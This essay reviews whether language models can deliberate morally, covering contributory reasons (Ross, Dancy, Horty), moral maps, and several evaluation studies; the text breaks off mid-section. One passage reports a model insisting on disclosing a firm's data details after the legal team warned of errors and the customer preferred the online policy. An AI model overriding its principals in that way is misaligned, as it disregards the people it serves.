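# Whether language models can carry out structured moral deliberation: contributory reasons, learned weights and moral maps

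## What is being asked of language models

Structured moral deliberation means reaching a moral verdict through explicit steps: setting out what is at stake in a case, excluding arguments that should not count at all, weighing the remaining reasons, revising the assessment when new facts appear, and stating a conclusion with its grounds. Hospital staff sometimes do this when they cannot agree about a patient. Some philosophers and engineers have recently proposed that a language model could do it too. A language model is a neural network that its developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and follow instructions. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

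Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, offers a detailed version of the proposal and illustrates the need for it with a care robot. Mr Johnson, a resident with severe cognitive impairment, is physically resisting medical treatment he needs and unintentionally endangering himself and people nearby. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would sedate him at once to minimise harm, though sedation may damage him psychologically and take away his dignity. A deontologist, who judges acts by the duties they respect or breach, would hesitate to override his autonomy but would accept that someone has to intervene. A virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do, would rule out harsh restraint and heavy sedation because they destroy empathy and trust. Yaacov's robot combines just enough sedation to relieve the acute distress with gentle physical guidance,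 without force, and reassuring words.

That combination is a verdict, and a system could reach it without deliberating. Yaacov more or less grants this. He discusses a method that Dognin and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which a system writes a short recommendation from each of several moral perspectives and merges them using weights learned from similar contexts. He accepts that such a system might well issue an instruction to calm Mr Johnson gently, with minimal sedation and a soft voice. He objects to what happens when someone reconsiders the case. Suppose a nurse notices that Mr Johnson struggles only when a carer touches his left arm. The resistance now looks like a response to pain, sedation loses much of its point, and the weights the system learned for agitated patients no longer fit the case. Someone who had deliberated would have a record of why sedation seemed right, which a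 verdict alone does not provide, and could revise the part that the nurse's observation undermines.

Yaacov's design has two components. The slow one deliberates entirely through language models. Once something has flagged a situation as morally significant (the paper assumes this step), the slow component builds a moral map, a structured representation of what is at stake and for whom. It filters out arguments that fail a moral threshold, a standard of admissibility that applies before any weighing. It then looks for a solution that meets every claim, a compromise, or a way to compensate whoever loses. If none of these works, it weighs the reasons for and against each option and picks the best supported. It learns how much weight to give different considerations partly from patterns in the moral choices of the community it serves. The fast component learns to approximate the slow one's outputs,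 for occasions that leave no time to deliberate. Mr Johnson's struggle is surely such an occasion, yet Yaacov has his robot resolve it by deliberating in real time, which fits a little awkwardly with the design.

Yaacov calls this design a "conceptual blueprint" and reports no implementation or test of it. He wrote the robot's response to Mr Johnson himself, as an illustration. He also leaves open how the system would determine that its map was complete enough, which prompts would get a language model to reason this way, and how the system should choose when the weights are close. Evidence on whether the design could work therefore has to come from experiments that other researchers ran, mostly for other purposes.

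### Rules, imitation and language

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build systems that behave ethically, is older than language models. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, divides its methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, a division that *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) traces to Allen, Smit and Wallach in 2005. Top-down designers assume that people already know enough about ethics and need only translate that knowledge into a program. For instance, they have tried to formalise Kant's categorical imperative and the doctrine of double effect, which under certain conditions permits an act that causes foreseen but unintended harm. Such programs adapt badly. A programmer who writes a rule against sedation without consent must decide in advance what consent means for a man in Mr Johnson's state, and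 the rule does not change if the case turns out differently. According to Yaacov, coding several theories at once has not helped much, because these systems still select one theory for each decision. A robot of this kind could follow the consequentialist or the deontologist, but could not work out a response that takes both into account.

Bottom-up designers let the system learn from examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, drawn from existing datasets annotated by crowdworkers. A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), pointed out that such training fits p(j | s), the probability that an annotator gives judgement j of situation s. Consulting the model is therefore at best like polling the population that supplied the judgements. The philosopher Peter Railton had made a related point in the Future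 of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). He observed that average moral opinion has changed a good deal over the past two or three centuries, and that most of us think some of the change was improvement. Moral practice includes criticising and correcting what people happen to think, which a poll cannot do.

Language models reopened the question. The philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that until about the middle of 2022 he mostly thought technical machine ethics was a waste of time, because no system came near the perception of morally relevant facts that even rudimentary moral skill requires. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay of July 2026, he dates the change to models that developers had trained to follow instructions. These models work in ordinary language, which is how people state moral arguments. A model can take in Mr Johnson's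 case as a nurse would describe it, write out the argument against restraint, raise an objection and answer it, without a programmer first having to turn "dignity" into a variable. The arguments it writes may still have nothing to do with the answer it gives, and understanding why requires knowing roughly how developers make these models.

### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, developers train a network on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. They adjust its parameters (billions of numbers) so that it assigns a higher probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Delphi was trained in much the same way, but on different material. A general body of text includes court opinions, advice columns, philosophy papers and family quarrels, and a network that predicts these well has to pick up something of how people argue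 about right and wrong as well as what they conclude. Lazar believes that models clearly acquire some moral understanding at this stage, but he finds it puzzling that they should learn good moral reasoning from data that contain so much bad moral reasoning.

A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions until it has had further training, called post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and a model's comparisons replace many of the human ones. Lazar favours the theory that a pretrained model can produce a vast number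 of characters and that post-training makes one of them dominant. If that is right, a model's moral conduct may be steadiest in situations that resemble its post-training. Lazar presents this as a hypothesis that his group has yet to test.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the model predicts each new token from all the text so far, writing "he may be in pain" can affect what follows. Yaacov's deliberation would presumably take place in the chain of thought. However, neither pretraining nor post-training guarantees that the written reasoning produced the answer.

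### Performance and competence

A language model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, by whatever process, and moral competence if it produces them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Julia Haas and colleagues argued for applying this distinction to language models in *Nature* in 2026, and one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained it to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party, whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's answers would depend on whether there was a party, but not on the day of the week. May does not believe that current systems are competent in this sense, though he thinks future ones might be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview,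 notes that it is contested whether one may speak of moral competence in language models at all. I think most experimenters would agree that the definition can survive that dispute, because it concerns what the outputs depend on, which can be tested by altering the case.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans report a test of this kind on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played an agent choosing between two actions in three scripted situations: a chemical spill, a possible sale to a confused elderly customer, and a customer's question about a financial firm's data policy. Rewording a situation without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. The researchers also scored each model from 0 to 1, combining stability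 under rewording with three other marks of a coherent policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the spill and 0.21 on the data policy. The researchers acknowledge that three situations are a small sample, but the results show that a good score in one situation need not carry over to another.

Lazar also distinguishes two kinds of competence. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to act as one's reasons support. A person can have one without the other, as when someone knows exactly what she ought to do but does something else, or is reliably kind but cannot explain her actions at all. A model could likewise write an exemplary analysis of Mr Johnson's case and then, when controlling the robot, choose the full dose because the care plan mentions one. In their 2026 survey *Beyond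 Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar hold that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour conforms to them, and that current models understand far more than they act on.

### Five abilities

The proposal requires a language model to do at least five things. It must represent the case, which for Mr Johnson means identifying his distress, his impaired capacity to consent, the danger to bystanders and the need for treatment. It must weigh these against one another and revise its view when the nurse mentions the arm. It must also explain its conclusion by citing what actually produced it, and act on that conclusion when it controls the robot.

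Other researchers divide the subject differently, but for similar reasons. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, distinguish between identifying the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing the considerations, and recommending an action that fits. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of model abilities, lists moral judgement separately from moral motivation (standing by the judgement) and moral implementation (carrying it out under pressure).

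A model that succeeds at one of the five may still fail at the next. Zhu and Lazar asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and compared the lists with criteria that philosophers had written. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' content, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 89.0%. When asked to analyse the dilemmas, the small model scored 53.5% against the same criteria and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.9%. Zhu and Lazar attribute part of the shortfall to badly worded criteria, but they too insist that listing considerations and organising them into an answer are different tasks.

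A model can also weigh reasons consistently but fail to revise its judgment when new facts call for it, or the reverse. In the data-policy scenario of Libert and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, whatever the stakes, which suggests a settled view of how much transparency matters. But transcripts show it still insisting on disclosure after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 chose correctly whenever an added fact settled the conflict, but its choices were erratic when nothing settled it.

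Most published tests bear on these abilities only indirectly. Snoswell and colleagues examined 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, 33 required a justification, and 23 looked at whether models attend to the morally relevant features of a case. Three tested whether a model can recognize that it needs more information before judging. Only two used an interactive setting, where one decision changes the situation the model faces next.

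## Contributory reasons: considerations that count without deciding

When Yaacov's system finds no solution that satisfies everyone, it weighs the contributory reasons, which are considerations that count for or against each option without settling the matter alone. Mr Johnson's distress is a reason to sedate him and the loss of dignity is a reason not to, whatever the robot finally does.

The classic account of contributory reasons is in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Ross thought that the promise carries some weight, but that preventing the accident carries more. He found the views of Kant and G. E. Moore too simple. Kant, as Ross reads him, would allow no exception to the duty to keep promises for the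 sake of relieving distress. Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good, so that a promise matters only through its results. Ross replied that if he could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep the promise, so it must carry some weight of its own.

Ross called what the promise creates a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper if the act had no other morally significant features. He apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may be an illusion, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. The person who goes to prevent the accident still has a prima facie duty to her friend. Ross listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement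 and not injuring others, but did not claim the list was complete. He thought these general duties were as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic. He considered a verdict about a particular act never more than a considered opinion, however, because no further principle determines which duty is more pressing. He compared reaching such a verdict to judging a poem's overall beauty when only some of its qualities are beautiful.

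A decisive reason, by contrast, settles what someone ought to do in the case at hand. The same consideration can be contributory in one case and decisive in another. The promise to the friend, for example, would have been decisive if there had been no accident. A rule, in the strict sense, is supposed to be decisive every time it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that two such rules cannot both be true if they ever conflict over the same act, so a morality made up of them cannot include real conflicts of reasons. A preference is a fact about what somebody wants. It may provide a contributory reason, as Mr Johnson's wish to be left alone does, but a promiser who would rather stay at home does not owe her friend any less.

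### When a promise stops counting

For Ross, the weight of a promise depends on the circumstances, but the fact that an act breaks a promise always counts against it to some degree. Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), denies that reasons have to be so constant. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another, a view called holism about reasons. Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007) gives an example that holists use. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but holists say it is no reason at all if you had stolen the book. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

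Dancy explains such changes by separating reasons from the conditions under which they operate. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout by Berker, sets out Dancy's vocabulary, which a single case can illustrate. Clara promises to lend her neighbour Ben £500 on Friday, because he has told her that his mother has died and he cannot pay the undertaker. Her promise is a favourer, a fact that counts for handing over the money. On Thursday her son turns out to need urgent dental treatment that will cost the same £500. His need is a disfavourer, because it counts against handing over the money.

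Other facts alter how much the promise counts. If Ben has signed a contract with the undertaker, relying on Clara's word, that is an intensifier and makes the promise weigh more. If his sister has offered to cover half the bill, that is an attenuator and makes it weigh less. The fact that Clara promised freely is an enabler. Without it the promise would give her no reason to pay, but it isn't an extra reason itself.

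Suppose instead that there is no dental bill, but Ben's mother is alive and he invented the funeral to get the money. The fraud is a disabler, a fact that stops another fact, here Clara's promise, from being a reason. Dancy's example, a promise made under duress, has the same structure. Clara may keep her £500 in both versions, so a system that recorded only verdicts would treat them alike. But when the dental treatment outweighs the promise, the promise still counts. Clara owes Ben an explanation and perhaps a smaller loan, and if the dentist turns out to charge nothing, she should keep her promise after all. If Ben has lied, she owes him none of this. He might still find £500 useful, but that is a reason of beneficence, and the promise adds nothing to it.

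### From holism to particularism

Dancy uses holism to defend particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of moral principles. Berker notes that critics of single-principle theories, particularists among them, doubt that anyone could program morality into a computer even in principle. He reconstructs the particularists' argument roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary facts about an action, such as that it breaks a promise or causes pain, give rise to reasons for and against it, and these reasons together make it right or wrong.
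2. A fact that gives rise to a reason in one context may give rise to no reason, or to an opposite one, in another.
3. The way reasons combine into a verdict also varies with context, and no finite formula captures how.
4. A moral principle has to say which facts always give rise to which reasons, or how reasons always combine, or which facts always make an action right or wrong.
5. Therefore any moral principle of finite length has exceptions, and moral judgement cannot depend on having exceptionless ones.

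The second premise is holism, which Dancy supports with examples like the stolen book and by comparing moral reasons with reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should have a different logic from other reasons.

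One might object that such examples describe the reason incompletely. On this view, Clara's full reason was that she had freely promised someone who had told her the truth, and that counts in favour wherever it occurs. Dancy replies that a reason expanded in this way will keep expanding until it includes nearly every fact about the situation, and nobody could deliberate with it. Berker doubts this because he finds it difficult to think of more than three or four candidate conditions for any of Dancy's cases.

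Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, also describes an intermediate position, weak particularism, on which some considerations change direction with context and others never do. Dancy himself has conceded that a "privileged few" reasons may be constant, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. A system built on holism could therefore still always count cruelty against an act.

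### Principles that allow for exceptions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge dispute the step from holism to particularism. In *Principled Ethics* (2006) they hold that even if a fact's moral effect varies, a principle may describe how it varies. An example is "A promise gives the promiser a reason to keep it, unless the other party obtained it by fraud or duress." This principle lets a promise count in one case and not in another, as holism requires, but it has no exceptions if its list of disablers is complete. Kant arguably reasoned this way about happiness, holding that it counts in favour of an act when its pursuit is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. *Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge 2007) accordingly describes the argument from holism to particularism as unsound or question-begging.

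Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principle that happened to hold would be a "cosmic accident", and moral philosophers should not spend their time looking for accidents. McKeever and Ridge respond in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness simply were pleasure without malice, the principle that pleasure is good unless malicious would be no accident, even though it allows pleasure to count in some cases and not in others. This limited point seems right. Holism alone does not show that principles are impossible, nor does it supply any.

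They also argue that people could not reliably judge new cases unless a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters operated in regular ways. Particularists instead compare what an experienced judge knows to knowing the word "and", which a competent speaker uses correctly in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without having reduced its uses to a core meaning. Language models also learn to use "and" from examples, without being given a definition. If moral concepts work similarly, a model could learn when promises count even if its designer could not write down the principle about fraud. But the designer would then have no written principle to check the model's judgements against.

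### Can a reason count if nothing is constant?

Berker objects that particularists cannot explain what they mean by a reason if they accept both holism and the third premise, that no finite formula captures how reasons combine. They cannot say that a reason is a fact that would decide the case if nothing else were relevant, because a fact that passes this test in one context passes it in all, which contradicts holism. They also cannot say that it is a fact whose removal would make the action less right, because on their view removing one fact may change what the others contribute. They can say only that a reason counts towards an action's being right, or simply in its favour.

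Berker uses simple algebra to show what this requires. Let r₁ and r₂ be the reasons that two features of an action provide, with positive numbers for reasons in favour and negative numbers for reasons against. If the total case for the action is r₁ + r₂, a reason in favour always strengthens the case and a reason against always weakens it. The same is true of r₁³ + r₂, because cubing preserves a number's sign. But if the total is r₁² + r₂ and r₁ is −3, a reason against the action adds 9 to the case for it. If the total is r₁ × r₂, whether a reason in favour helps or harms the case depends on the other reason. Berker calls a method of combining reasons quasi-additive if each reason always makes a discernible contribution in its own direction. He says that "counting in favour" makes sense only if the method is quasi-additive, and asks how particularists could know that a method is quasi-additive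 when they say nobody can write it down.

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that people need not know the whole method for combining reasons. Suppose that reasons against an action count double in some contexts, and that no finite statement can specify all of these contexts. Each reason still counts either for or against the action. Lechler suggests it may be enough that the way someone combines reasons in the case before her respects which side each reason is on.

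Dancy makes his view harder to defend by saying that adding a second reason on the same side can weaken the case. He cites a joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Lechler doesn't think the joke supports Dancy, since small portions of terrible food are hardly a drawback, and offers a better example. You are deciding whether to go to a bar with live music and learn that the musicians are bad. Then you learn that they play folk, which you don't much like but find bearable when it's played badly. With invented numbers, the bad playing might count −6. The folk music counts −1 but weakens the −6 to −3, for a total of −4, so a second reason against going has left you less reluctant to go. Lechler distinguishes the folk music's direct contribution, which is negative, from its indirect effect as an attenuator of the other reason, and argues that only the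 direct contribution of a reason against going has to count against going.

I find this reply persuasive about the meaning of "reason", though it does not show that the third premise is true. Structured moral deliberation doesn't depend on that premise. A system can let fraud cancel a promise's force and still combine the remaining reasons by a method that someone could write down. Lechler also points out that Dancy imagines people taking in considerations one at a time and revising earlier weights as they go, whereas Berker's functions start from fixed weights. Dancy's picture is closer to what should happen when the nurse mentions Mr Johnson's left arm.

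### Reasons as default rules

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic in which finite rules produce much of the behaviour that holists describe. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) he represents reasons by default rules, which license a conclusion unless something defeats them. A rule X → Y means that X supports Y by default. When X holds, the rule is triggered and X is a reason for Y. Rules also have priorities, and one triggered rule defeats another if it has higher priority and supports a contrary conclusion.

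Clara's case with the dental bill needs two rules:

- d₁: Clara promised → she pays Ben.
- d₂: her son needs the treatment → she does not pay Ben.
- Priority: d₂ ranks above d₁.

Both facts hold, so both rules are triggered. The verdict comes from a stable set of rules, which contains exactly those triggered rules that no higher-ranking rule defeats and whose conclusion does not conflict with what the set already supports. Of the four possible sets, only the one containing just d₂ is stable, so Clara ought not to pay. The set containing just d₁ is unstable because d₂ defeats d₁. The set containing both is unstable because it implies that Clara pays and does not pay. The empty set is unstable because nothing in it opposes d₂, so d₂ belongs in it. Yet d₁ is still triggered, so Clara's promise is still a reason to pay.

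Horty's logic also allows rules that remove other rules from consideration. To handle the fraud, we can add d₃: Ben obtained the promise by fraud → set d₁ aside. Once d₃ applies, d₁ is no longer triggered, and the promise gives Clara no reason to pay even if her son needs no dental treatment. The logic therefore distinguishes two cases that look the same from the verdict alone. It also supports McKeever and Ridge, because three finite rules make the promise count in one context and not in another. A particularist could answer that somebody had to think of d₃, and that the next case will need a d₄. The reason for ranking a child's treatment above a promise to a neighbour also has to come from outside the logic. And in its basic form, the logic doesn't let two weaker reasons together defeat a stronger one, although people seem to reason that way quite often.

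### Do models respond to morally relevant context?

A language model that treats reasons as contributory must let a feature's effect on its judgement vary with the morally relevant context, and it must keep taking an outweighed reason into account after deciding against it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, March 2026) studied how judgements vary with context in 22 models. These ranged from about 4 billion parameters to more than 600 billion and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models. Some of their developers have since released newer models.

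The researchers began with an existing set of dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each dilemma and checked the results by hand. One variation spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the agent, so that "hostages" became "your family". The full set had 302 base dilemmas and 585 variations. Each model answered every version 60 times, with the wording of the question and the order of the options varied. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, but a check with it turned on showed only marginal differences.

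In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all became more willing to break it in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept strictly to the rules in the base dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect and personal closeness the smallest, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found a different order, with closeness moving respondents by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit benefits by 8.3.

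Matching people's judgements on the base dilemmas did not guarantee that a model's judgements would change in response to the same considerations. GPT-4o mini matched the human majority's leaning, or its lack of one, in 65% of the surveyed dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, a much weaker model based on Mistral 7B, did so in only 35%, yet the changes in its judgements under vivid descriptions correlated better with the changes in people's (0.61 against 0.50). These correlations are rough because they are based on 20 dilemmas.

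I think the shifts under the three variations are not equally good evidence that models weigh reasons in context. Replacing strangers with family changes a morally relevant fact, because on Ross's view the relation of child to parent or friend to friend is itself the basis of a duty. Spelling out the benefit or adding "terrified screams" is meant to leave the outcome unchanged. If the hostages were already going to die, saying so more forcefully gives nobody a new reason to kill the gang leader. A model whose answers shift more with emphasis than with family ties may be responding to how prominently the text mentions a consideration rather than to how much it should count. People's answers also shifted with emphasis, so this fault is hardly unique to models.

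Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could adjust the sensitivity. In Llama 3.1 8B, they computed the average difference between the model's internal activity on base dilemmas and on variations, then added or subtracted multiples of it while the model answered. Adding it increased the shifts, and subtracting enough of it removed or reversed them, with scores on tests of general ability falling by 1 to 3 points. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. This adjustment is too crude for a holist, because whether a family tie should count depends on the case. It may justify a parent spending her savings on her own child, but not a judge acquitting his own child.

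All the variations gave the model more encouragement to break the rule, and none introduced a fact that should cancel a reason the way Ben's fraud cancels the promise. The study recorded only which action a model chose, so it cannot show whether a model that chose to kill the gang leader still treated the rule against killing as a reason. In Clara's case, one could test this by asking the model what she owes Ben afterwards.

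## Moral maps: representing what is at stake in a case

A system can work out what Clara still owes Ben only if it keeps track of her promise after deciding against keeping it. In Yaacov's design, it would do this in the moral map, which records who is affected, the options, the considerations, and how the considerations bear on the options.

The map starts as a sketch of who has a stake in the situation and roughly where their claims conflict. The system makes it using facts about the situation and moral knowledge from its training. Yaacov stresses that this sketch frames the case without judging it. The map grows during deliberation. When Yaacov considers training the fast component on finished maps, he describes them as containing the arguments that passed the filter and the weights the system gave them. The term therefore covers both the initial sketch and the record of the deliberation.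 Most of this section concerns the sketch, because a system cannot weigh a consideration it never put on the map.

The system first uses the sketch to look for a way to resolve the conflict. Following the philosopher Daniel Statman, Yaacov reserves the word "dilemma" for cases in which every available action involves a significant moral loss and no solution preserves all the legitimate claims. Most conflicts are not dilemmas in this sense. He imagines a robot nurse with one patient who wants a breeze and another who is sensitive to cold. Opening the window would please the first and disturb the second, but a quiet fan beside the first patient's bed would suit both. The robot can find this solution only if it has recorded why each patient cares about the window. If it had recorded only that one wants the window open and the other wants it shut, it could do little more than choose between them.

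While trying out solutions, the system checks whether its factual assumptions are true, whether its arguments are valid and whether it has overlooked anything, and adds the answers to the map. If no solution works, it expands the map as far as it can before weighing. It also assesses then how far each loss could be repaired. Yaacov describes a choice between two serious, irreversible injuries. One would also destroy the person's vocation or sense of identity, while the other would leave room for some recovery. Compensation would not undo either injury, but this difference still matters when comparing them. The losing claim stays on the map after the decision because it may create a duty to apologise or make amends.

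### A map of Mr Johnson's case

The table below is one possible moral map of Mr Johnson's case, built from the facts Yaacov gives. Yaacov does not draw a map for the case or say what kinds of link a map should contain. He also does not separately discuss two of the options in the table, restraining Mr Johnson by force and leaving him alone for the moment.

| Consideration | Whom it concerns | Sedate fully | Restrain by force | Leave alone for now | Light sedation, gentle guidance, reassurance |
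|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He needs the treatment | Mr Johnson | for | for | against | for |
| His struggling endangers people | Mr Johnson, people nearby | for | for | against | for |
| He is resisting | Mr Johnson | against | against | for | against |
| Sedation may harm him psychologically and cost him dignity | Mr Johnson | against | no link | no link | against, but less |
| Harsh treatment destroys trust | Mr Johnson, his carers | against | against | no link | no link |

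"For" marks a link of support and "against" a link of opposition. Mr Johnson's cognitive impairment has no row because by itself it is not a reason for or against any of the four options. It does affect the third row. If he cannot understand what the treatment is for, his resistance has less authority than an informed refusal would. This is a link of defeat, in which a fact weakens or cancels another consideration, as Ben's fraud cancelled Clara's promise. A consideration that is only outweighed is not defeated in this sense. Being outweighed is a result of weighing, so it does not belong on a map drawn before the weighing.

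A list would contain the same five considerations plus the impairment, but without the links, and a bare verdict would leave out the considerations as well. Someone working from the list might mistakenly count the impairment as a sixth consideration in favour of sedation, although it does not make him more dangerous or the treatment more necessary. The list also wouldn't show why the last option is promising. In the table, the objections to sedation depend on the dose and the objection to restraint depends on its harshness, so an option with a lower dose and milder restraint might keep most of the benefit.

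The table is also limited because it treats each option as fixed and distinguishes strong objections from weak ones in only one cell. Its five rows may not be enough, either. Mr Johnson may have said years ago how he wanted to be treated if he lost his faculties, and examining the existing rows more carefully would not reveal that.

### Finding the considerations

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can supply the rows of such a table. The researchers gave twelve short cases from published collections to six models, all of which now have successors: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, divided 100 points of importance among them, explained why each feature mattered, drew a conclusion, and named any further information that might be relevant. Members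 of the public did the same. The researchers collected four to six human answers to each case and used the best, so the models' answers were compared with something better than an average person's.

A further 590 people then compared answers in pairs without knowing which came from models. From 2,016 planned comparisons, the researchers estimated a score β for each respondent using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that assessors prefer i's answer to j's is

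P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

The human score is set at zero, so GPT-4o's score of 0.33 for identifying features means that assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

Kilov and colleagues suspected that published cases made the first task too easy. People who write test cases usually leave out irrelevant details, choose verbs such as "steal" or "save" that already carry a judgement, and end with a question that signals a dilemma. Yaacov's description of Mr Johnson has some of these features, as it presents the treatment as essential and the danger as inadvertent. A nurse's notes from the same shift might also mention lunch, a visitor and a broken television, without describing anything as essential.

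For a second study, the researchers therefore took twelve new cases from an unpublished collection of everyday narratives. The cases mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, and the researchers used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language. They also recruited professional moral philosophers and used answers from nine of them. The table lists the statistically significant differences between the models and the lay respondents in both studies.

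| Task | First study: models that did better | Second study: models that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o (0.33), o1 (0.24), DeepSeek V3 (0.17), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.14) | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21), DeepSeek V3 (−0.14) |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o (0.28), o1 (0.25), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.18) | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.34), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.17) |
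| Giving reasons | GPT-4o (0.18) | None |
| Drawing a conclusion | Llama 3.3 (0.20) | None |
| Naming missing information | DeepSeek V3 (0.22), Llama 3.3 (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17), Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.16) | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The researchers call this reversal striking, but the differences are not very large. On identifying features, assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the human respondent about 53% of the time in the first study and 41% in the second. It is also hard to say what caused the change. The second set of cases had more irrelevant detail, but the cases were also new, so they could not have been in the models' training data, and different people wrote the human answers and judged them. Isolating the effect of the detail would require adding it to the original twelve cases. The researchers acknowledge that assessors may also have been responding partly to style. The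 philosophers did no better than the lay respondents on any of the five tasks, which suggests either that philosophical training helps little with cases like these or that lay assessors do not notice when it has helped.

Lazar, who worked on both studies, described a larger test in his July 2026 essay. His group combined the categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the main kinds of moral concern, with social settings ranging from intimate relationships to public life. They generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. Models identified the morally relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then with distractions added: irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript, or diversions taken from another study. Lazar gives no figures, but reports that models identified largely the same features in both versions. Only a relatively weak model with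 half a billion parameters performed badly.

This is evidence against the idea that clutter caused Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure, at least for newer models. But the test compares a model with itself, so a model that overlooked Mr Johnson's dignity both in the clean version and when the notes mentioned the television would still look robust. The result shows that models' lists are stable, not that they are right or complete. Other experiments have found that irrelevant emotional context can still shift models' verdicts. Lazar allows that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones. He also claims, when introducing it, that models beat humans, "including philosophers", at identifying morally relevant features. But in the only one of Kilov and colleagues' two studies that included philosophers, no model did significantly better than the lay respondents at this task, and the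 philosophers did about as well as the lay respondents.

### Scoring analyses against experts' criteria

Checking whether a model's list is right requires something to compare it with. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) provides 1,000 dilemmas, each with a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for scoring a moral analysis. In just over half of the dilemmas, a person asks for advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide for itself. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each rubric.

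The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding what it describes. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the score for a dilemma is

score = Σ |wⱼ| cⱼ / Σ |wⱼ|.

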